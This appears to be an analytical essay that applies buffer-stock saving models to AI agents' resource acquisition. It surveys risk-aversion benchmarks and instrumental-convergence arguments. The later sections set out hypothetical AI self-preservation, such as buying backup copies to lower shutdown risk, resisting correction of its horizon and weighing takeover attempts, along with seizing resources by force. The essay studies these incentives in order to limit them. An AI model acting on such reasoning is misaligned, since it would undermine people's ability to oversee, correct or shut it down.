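*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal from the research organisation Forethought, uses the example of an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, where each unit of resources always makes one more. To this AI, an even chance of 50 or 150 units is as good as a certain 100, and an extra unit is worth the same either way, so income risk gives it no reason to save. It also never has enough, because the millionth paperclip counts as much as the first. If βR is below 1, it spends everything at once, and if βR is above 1, it keeps postponing spending, so it has no wealth target in either case.

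An agent with a linear goal can still be prudent, because prudence depends on how the value of the outcome changes with resources. If quadrupling resources only doubles the number of paperclips, the marginal value of resources is convex and the agent is prudent. The next table uses Kimball's precautionary premium, which is the certain loss that would affect saving as much as a risk does. The risk here is an even chance of gaining or losing $50.

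| Value of resources w, in dollars | Premium at $100 | Premium at $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: w | 0 | 0 |
| Square root: √w | 19.6 | 0.19 |
| Logarithm: log w | 25 | 0.25 |
| Exponential: 1 − e^(−0.01w) | 12 | 12 |

Forethought recommends training AI systems towards the exponential function in the last row, so that they prefer a small, likely payment to an unlikely takeover. It also likes that an agent with this function doesn't take more risks as it gets richer. For a saver, the same property can make wealth grow without limit despite impatience. That result doesn't carry over directly to these AI systems, because Forethought's function applies to total wealth and a saver's applies to each year's consumption. Forethought also expects these agents to avoid risky investments, which would make it hard for them to grow rich.

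A goal with a threshold does satiate. Suppose the first 100 units count equally and any beyond that count for nothing. If the agent is certain to get 110, an extra unit is worthless to it. If it will instead get 90 or 130 with equal chance, an extra unit is useful half the time, so the risk gives it a reason to save. If the agent is certain to get 90, an extra unit is always useful, but if it will instead get 70 or 110 with equal chance, an extra unit is useful only half the time, so the risk weakens its reason to save. The agent is therefore prudent when it expects slightly more than it needs, and the opposite when it expects slightly less.

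*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) studies agents whose survival depends on their resources, and likewise finds that this dependence can make them either more cautious or more willing to gamble. Mallen (2026), in *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, proposes satisfying an AI's unintended desires when doing so takes few resources. This would work best for goals with a low threshold. But if an agent can never be certain of reaching its threshold, an extra unit of resources may still make success slightly more likely.

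### Four candidates for a discount factor

**The discount factor in training.** Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding its actions, and the developer chooses how much later rewards count. With a factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 69 steps away counts half as much as one now. Those 69 steps take about a minute if each lasts a second, and about ten weeks if each lasts a day. In some systems, which choose each action by comparing estimates of discounted future reward, this factor corresponds to β. A language model generally doesn't make this calculation when it acts. The factor influenced which behaviour the training reinforced, but the goal the model learned may weigh 2030 against 2031 quite differently.

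**A time preference in the learned goal** corresponds exactly to a saver's β. If an agent values a result next year at 0.96 of the same result now, its β is 0.96, whether or not anyone intended it. Forethought assumes an AI discounts payments at 10 percent a year, the rate in Deaton's main example, but this is an illustration, not a measurement.

**A fixed deadline** gives full weight to everything before it and none to anything after it. Suppose an agent with a linear goal has 100, earns 10 percent a year and counts only what it achieves within ten years. If it has no other time preference, it invests everything, reaches 259 and spends it all at the end. With a β of 0.9 and no deadline, it would spend its 100 immediately. A deadline therefore ends accumulation without creating a wealth target. It acts like β only if the end comes at random, with the same chance every period. An episode limit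 in training has either effect only if the learned goal also stops at that limit.

If an agent cares only about what happens while it is running, a 5 percent yearly chance of shutdown multiplies its discount factor β by 0.95, as the risk of death does for a person. Even with β = 1 and R = 1.04, the product 0.95βR is 0.988, which is below 1, so the agent is impatient.

The risk of shutdown gives an AI no reason to discount a goal about the world after shutdown. If it wants a forest to be standing in 2100, it has no reason to value that less because it may not be running then. But it may lose control of its assets if it is shut down, which is a reason to buy the forest now rather than save. That reason disappears if copies or successors with the same goal would inherit the assets. Forethought leaves open whether copies of a model running separately would care about resources that go to other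 copies.

An agent may also be able to spend resources to make shutdown less likely, whereas the mortal savers in the earlier models cannot extend their lives. If the agent can do this, the threat of shutdown may become a reason to hold more resources.

### How patient language models appear to be

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave language models a standard set of 27 choices between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later. They summarised patience with a number k, where money D days away is worth 1/(1 + kD) of its face value. The models' k was below 0.005, between a third and an eighth of the human value of about 0.013. Money 30 days away therefore kept at least 87 percent of its value for the models and about 72 percent for people.

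These models are still far less patient than the savers in most buffer-stock models. If the formula held for a full year, money a year away would be worth about 39 to 63 percent of its face value, compared with 96 percent at β = 0.96. But the questions concern small sums and delays of up to about six months, so the formula may not apply to a full year.

The answers are also unstable. In tests by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning made a small model more biased towards the present and a somewhat larger one more patient. In *Artificial Finance* (2025), seven models ranked near the patient end of a comparison with 53 countries, but four had discount factors above 1. Taken literally, these values mean that the four models valued later money more than immediate money and would accumulate wealth without limit at any positive return. The paper treats them as a sign of incoherent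 answers. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most models did not choose to wait more often when waiting paid more.

It is also unclear whose patience these tests measure. *EconEvals* (2025) asks models to choose, on a user's behalf, between $100 now and more money later. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model explains that it has no use for money and had estimated a typical human discount rate. This explanation may not describe what happened inside the model, but a model imitating people would give the same answers. Neither paper's results give us a β for an agent's own resources.

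Deadlines have a clearer effect, at least on capable models. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked models to choose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, with deadlines of one to five years that only the smaller sum could meet. A small Qwen model chose the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on which option was presented first. Of the 30 models they tested, only leading commercial ones chose correctly in 95 to 100 percent of cases.

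### How cautious they appear to be

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, measured how much expected money models give up to avoid a gamble. Each gamble paid half or one and a half times its average, with equal chance. These are the odds of the first worked example, where a saver with logarithmic utility would give up 13.4 percent. We can therefore convert the results into relative risk aversion, γ, on the assumption that the gamble is all the decision-maker has:

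| Model | Given up at an average of $10 | Implied γ | Given up at $10 million | Implied γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 0.7 | 24% | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 0.4 | 15% | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 0.4 | 15% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0 | 8% | 0.6 |

For two smaller models, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 8B, γ stayed close to zero throughout. The others became more cautious as the stakes rose, but their γ increased far less than the millionfold rise that exponential utility would have produced.

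Researchers disagree about whether such numbers describe a lasting trait. Mikaelson and colleagues reworded a small gamble in dozens of ways, and the answers of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 hardly changed. The researchers suspect that these models calculate the average payoff, which would explain why their answers are stable and close to risk-neutral. Claude Opus 5 was less stable. The certain amount it treated as equal to a gamble worth 10 tokens on average changed by up to 1.5 tokens depending on how the gamble was presented. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found risk aversion in all twelve models they tested, but their estimates also changed with the prompt. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026), however, the models' order from most to least cautious tended to hold across three tasks,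 so a model's rank may be more reliable than its γ.

Instructions and training can change that γ. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025), prompts that called for caution lowered risk-taking scores from the mid-to-high 20s to the low 20s, and aggressive prompts raised them to between 30 and 45. Buchanan and Foster trained a model to have a chosen risk attitude. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026), Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues tested whether such training carries over to new situations. Forethought describes the result as substantial but imperfect transfer from low stakes to astronomically high ones.

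Mikaelson and colleagues came closer to testing choices about an agent's own resources when they told models that their winnings would determine how many extra processor cores they received. Only Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 clearly became more cautious. In another test, Opus 5 chose to make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review rather than accept an even chance of making either 10 or 80 that way. It cited the value of human oversight in its written explanation, so we can infer little from this choice about how quickly extra autonomy loses value for it.

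All these gambles measure risk aversion, which does not by itself produce precautionary saving, as quadratic utility shows. To measure prudence, researchers would have to let a model save over several periods and test whether it saves more when its future supply is less certain.

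## Whether AI resource acquisition would stop at a finite stock

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to acquire resources unless something explicitly counteracted the tendency, even if no one designed them to want wealth. Buffer-stock savers can always use more wealth too, yet they stop adding to it. Whether an AI agent would also stop depends on its patience, its costs and its competitors.

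### Why very different goals might call for resources

In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) describes a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. More computing power would improve its play, and money would pay for chess books and tutors, so the robot has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. Omohundro does not discount later wins. He expects agents to acquire resources early, because they can then use them for longer and keep others from taking them first. He says a rational system divides its resources so that an extra unit would add equally to expected utility in every use. This rule does not determine how much the robot should have in total.

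Bostrom describes the instrumental convergence thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Some intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources, help achieve a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He thinks a superintelligence without serious rivals would have reason to acquire resources without limit under an extremely wide range of final goals.

Bostrom argues that a superintelligence may never stop acquiring resources, even with steeply diminishing returns, if acquiring more keeps getting easier. Even one that cared only about its home planet could use resources from elsewhere to build defences, or computers for working out how to run the planet better. Self-replicating spacecraft would make those resources easy to gather, since the agent would only have to build the first successful one itself.

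Bostrom also considers an agent that discounts the future. Discounting reduces the present value of what a later spacecraft would bring back and of the resources needed to launch it by the same factor, so launching doesn't stop being worthwhile at some later date. This is correct, but it also means that an agent for which launching isn't worthwhile now may never start. Suppose a spacecraft takes 50 years to bring resources back and β is 0.96 a year. At any date, the agent should launch it only if it brings back more than about 7.7 times the resources used. Bostrom's conclusion therefore needs a high enough return, just as a saver with this β accumulates without limit only if R is high enough.

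*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turned the argument into theorems. Its agent acts in a universe of separate regions and cares only about the final state, so it doesn't mind waiting. If the agent has no preference about what happens in one region, can take resources from there without using up more than it gains, and needs them to achieve a better result elsewhere, then every optimal plan interferes with that region. This remains true if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as it gains more elsewhere than it could lose there.

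In the simplest example, each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants ones in the regions it cares about. Turning a zero into a one takes a unit of energy, which the agent can get by permanently destroying a bit. If there are enough zeros to change in the regions it cares about, it will destroy all the bits, or all but one, in a region it doesn't care about. But if only two zeros remained to change, it would need to destroy only two bits and would have no use for the rest. The theorems therefore show that an agent will take resources it has a use for, but they don't show that its uses are unlimited.

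### From useful to worth pursuing

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that resources can be useful to an agent without being worth acquiring. Being a billionaire would help him pursue his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one because of the time and the risk of failure. He also imagines an AI that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, which in a saving model would make it extremely impatient. It goes straight to the shop because gathering resources would delay the milk.

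Gallow then asks what an agent would choose if its desires were drawn at random. In a one-off choice between two options, it is equally likely to prefer either. With more options, it is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. In sequences of decisions, he finds that the agent tends to protect its current desires and keep more choices open for later, but has no general tendency to acquire resources.

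The results for one-off decisions have little bearing on resource acquisition, because agents acquire resources to be in a better position later. The tendency to keep choices open is more relevant, since money and computing power often do that. Gallow accepts that acquiring resources and keeping choices open can overlap in particular decisions but does not treat them as the same.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly defends the convergence claim. He measures power by the range of outcomes, and probabilities of outcomes, that an agent can bring about. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the position widens the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power could have this effect, though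 he acknowledges that this idealizes them.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can then predict every choice. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets an agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other option lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. The best choice depends on how easy the agent is to please:

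| Agent | Chance of a good outcome if it rules one out | Chance of a good outcome if it favours one |
|---|---|---|
| Happy with nine of the ten outcomes | 100% | 92% |
| Happy with only one | 11% | 25% |

Tarsney thinks the convergence claim predicts behaviour best when an agent has a good chance of nearly absolute power, which is useful for almost any goal. The claim predicts much less in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and uses up resources.

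Other critics object that the argument does not show how much power an agent would seek. Thorstad argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the formal results do not strongly support fears of catastrophe. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that most people sometimes pursue money and other forms of power, whereas the catastrophe argument requires agents that pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently. *The Veto Variable* (2026) defends a version of the convergence claim but concedes that we cannot make a prediction from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size.

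### The case for a finite stock

Buffer-stock models offer a way to work out how large a stock of resources an AI would acquire. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proves that extra options cannot worsen the best result an agent can expect, as long as its existing options remain available at no extra cost. Similarly, a saver would never turn down free money, but she stops accumulating because saving more means giving up consumption now. An agent can therefore always have a use for more resources and still keep a finite stock.

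An AI agent might stop accumulating resources for four reasons found in these models. If it is impatient, holding resources delays results it would rather have now. If it holds them as a precaution and has a suitable goal, each further unit adds less safety than the last. Storage, decay or the risk of seizure may become a greater burden as the stock grows. And if many agents compete for the same assets, they push down the return until only the most patient still want to accumulate. Bostrom accepts part of this case, saying that agents that cannot acquire resources easily, or that have equally powerful competitors, may often not find further acquisition worthwhile.

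Intelligence alone guarantees none of these limits. Bostrom also argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. If so, a very capable agent could be patient or impatient. Even if patient agents were rare, they might end up with most of the resources, as patient savers can.

### What a finite buffer leaves open

Precaution is only one reason to acquire resources. Omohundro's robot buys computing power to win games, whether or not its budget is at risk. Impatience limits such purchases too, since at β = 0.95 one that costs 100 now has to bring in more than 105 next year. But this limit is weak for long-lasting assets. An asset that yields 1 a year forever, starting next year, is worth 19 to this agent today. If a rival is about to take it for good, the agent has a reason to act at once. And if the agent values resources for their own sake, as some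 savers value wealth, impatience may not stop it from acquiring more.

An AI system can also keep a small stock of a resource while using very large amounts of it. A system that consumes 1,000 megawatt-hours of electricity a day and stores half a day's supply holds only 500 megawatt-hours, but it uses 365,000 in a year. Buffer-stock models take income as given, and the saver decides only how much of it to keep. Much of the concern about AI is how much an agent would take in the first place, which cannot be inferred from the wealth target.

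Impatience can even make an agent deplete resources sooner. Suppose an agent with a steady use for wood controls a forest whose timber grows by 4 percent a year. With β = 0.99, it gains by letting the trees grow, but with β = 0.90, it would rather cut them all down now, which destroys the forest even though the agent ends up with no stock.

A finite ratio of wealth to income also doesn't limit total wealth if income keeps growing. An AI agent that used its resources to increase its own income could easily satisfy the growth impatience condition while its holdings grew without limit.

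A dominant agent may not face the falling returns that competing savers do. The single owner of capital in Aiyagari's economy stopped accumulating because her saving raised wages and lowered her return. An agent that can take resources by force does not have to pay higher prices as it takes more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that their agent trades only while trade yields more than force or other means. If Bostrom is right that better technology would also make resources easier to reach, the agent's return might stay high for a very long time.

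Even then, the stock would be finite. Bostrom expects the accelerating expansion of the universe to eventually put distant matter out of reach, but that limit is too remote to protect anyone on Earth. A better reply is that the objection applies only to an agent without effective opposition. If several agents of similar strength defend what they own, each must again use up resources to take more.

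### When resources can reduce the risk of shutdown

Carroll and Toche's formula shows how easily the limit can disappear when an agent's patience depends on its own safety. Suppose an AI agent has logarithmic utility and an income of 1 per period. Each period it has a 5 percent chance of losing that income for good (q = 0.05), and its savings earn 3 percent (R = 1.03). It has no time preference of its own. It cares only about what happens while it is running, so a 5 percent chance of shutdown each period gives it a β of 0.95. With these numbers, βR is 0.9785 and the formula gives a target of 22.7 periods of income. Now vary only the chance of shutdown:

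| Chance of shutdown per period | β | βR | Target, in periods of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.979 | 22.7 |
| 4% | 0.96 | 0.989 | 48.7 |
| 3% | 0.97 | 0.999 | 686 |
| 2% | 0.98 | 1.009 | none |
| 1% | 0.99 | 1.020 | none |

As the chance of shutdown falls, the target rises slowly at first, then very quickly, and disappears once the chance is below about 2.9 percent. If the agent can spend resources to bring the chance down from 5 to 1 percent, for example by paying for backup copies, no finite target remains. The agent may not need unusual wealth to do this. If protection costs ten periods of income, an agent saving towards a target of 22.7 can afford it before reaching that target.

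Whether an AI agent would spend resources to reduce its risk of shutdown depends on how much it values staying in operation, which the saving problem does not specify. If the risk is fixed, adding a constant to the agent's utility in every period it runs does not change how much it saves. If the agent can reduce the risk, the same constant makes survival more valuable. Lowering the chance of shutdown in each period from 5 to 1 percent raises the agent's expected running time from 20 periods to 100, so an agent that gains much from each period would spend a lot on that reduction.

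Whether the stock stays finite also depends on how the agent pays for protection. A one-off payment or a fixed fee leaves βR above 1, so a rich enough agent can accumulate without limit. A charge on a share of the agent's assets every period instead acts as a holding cost. A 1 percent charge is too small to restore a target, but 3 percent would bring the target back to 76 periods of income. People could also respond to a growing stock by monitoring the agent more closely, which would raise the chance of shutdown and strengthen the limit.

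### Goals that call for fewer resources

One way to limit acquisition is to give an AI a goal that it can fully achieve. Benson-Tilsen and Soares trace this idea to Herbert Simon, who proposed in 1956 that an agent could "satisfice", accepting any plan whose expected utility passes a threshold. But the threshold doesn't rule out extreme plans, and they object that such an agent might pass it by building a powerful second agent to pursue the goal.

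Bostrom describes an AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources to check its count. He says it would do so only if checking had no relevant downside. Suppose the chance of an undetected mistake is 1 percent and each check halves it. If each check lowers the agent's utility as much as a one-in-a-million chance of failure would, the agent stops after 13 checks. If that loss is a million times smaller, it stops after 33. Even a tiny fixed loss per check therefore keeps the stock small, but if the loss falls as fast as the benefit of checking, the agent need never stop.

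An easily satisfied agent also has less to gain from a gamble for power. Suppose an agent values its worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1, and that gaining absolute power would secure the best outcome but a failed attempt would bring the worst. An agent that expects 0.9 without trying should not try if the chance of failure is above 10 percent, while one that expects 0.1 should try even if the chance of failure is 89 percent. This is a reason to give an AI goals it can nearly achieve through ordinary cooperation. But Tarsney's ten-outcome example suggests that an agent that is happy with most outcomes would still benefit from the power to prevent the few bad ones.

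Risk aversion works similarly. Forethought's exponential utility function, which assigns w dollars a utility of 1 − e^(−0.01w), never exceeds 1. A guaranteed $230 has a utility of 0.90, so an AI with this function and no other resources would prefer it to a takeover attempt with less than a 90 percent chance of success, however much the takeover would bring. But if the AI thinks there is only an 80 percent chance that people will keep their promise, no promised payment can be worth more than 0.80 to it. And an AI that was nearly certain to succeed might find taking over the safer choice.

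Developers could also try to give AI systems short horizons, as with Gallow's milk-delivering agent. This removes most of the reason to build a stock, but, as in the forest example, such an agent may use up whatever is within reach. It would also be less useful for long projects. With a β of 0.9 per month, a result due in a year counts for 28 percent as much as the same result today, so the agent might prefer a much worse result it could deliver immediately. Companies that want AI systems to manage year-long research would have a reason to make them more patient.

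Impatience that is part of an agent's goal should be more durable than impatience that comes from the risk of shutdown, because the agent can reduce that risk by buying backups, but doing so doesn't change how much it values next year's results. If Omohundro is right that agents protect their utility functions, an impatient agent would also have a reason to resist becoming patient. That resistance would be a problem if developers had given the agent the wrong horizon and wanted to correct it.

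Developers could also train an AI to dislike acquiring power, whatever it would use that power for. Tarsney accepts that a strong enough aversion could outweigh any benefit of power. But he argues that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, we should consider an attraction to power just as likely as an aversion. The proposal therefore depends on whether developers can reliably choose an AI's goals, and Tarsney considers it unclear how hard that will be.
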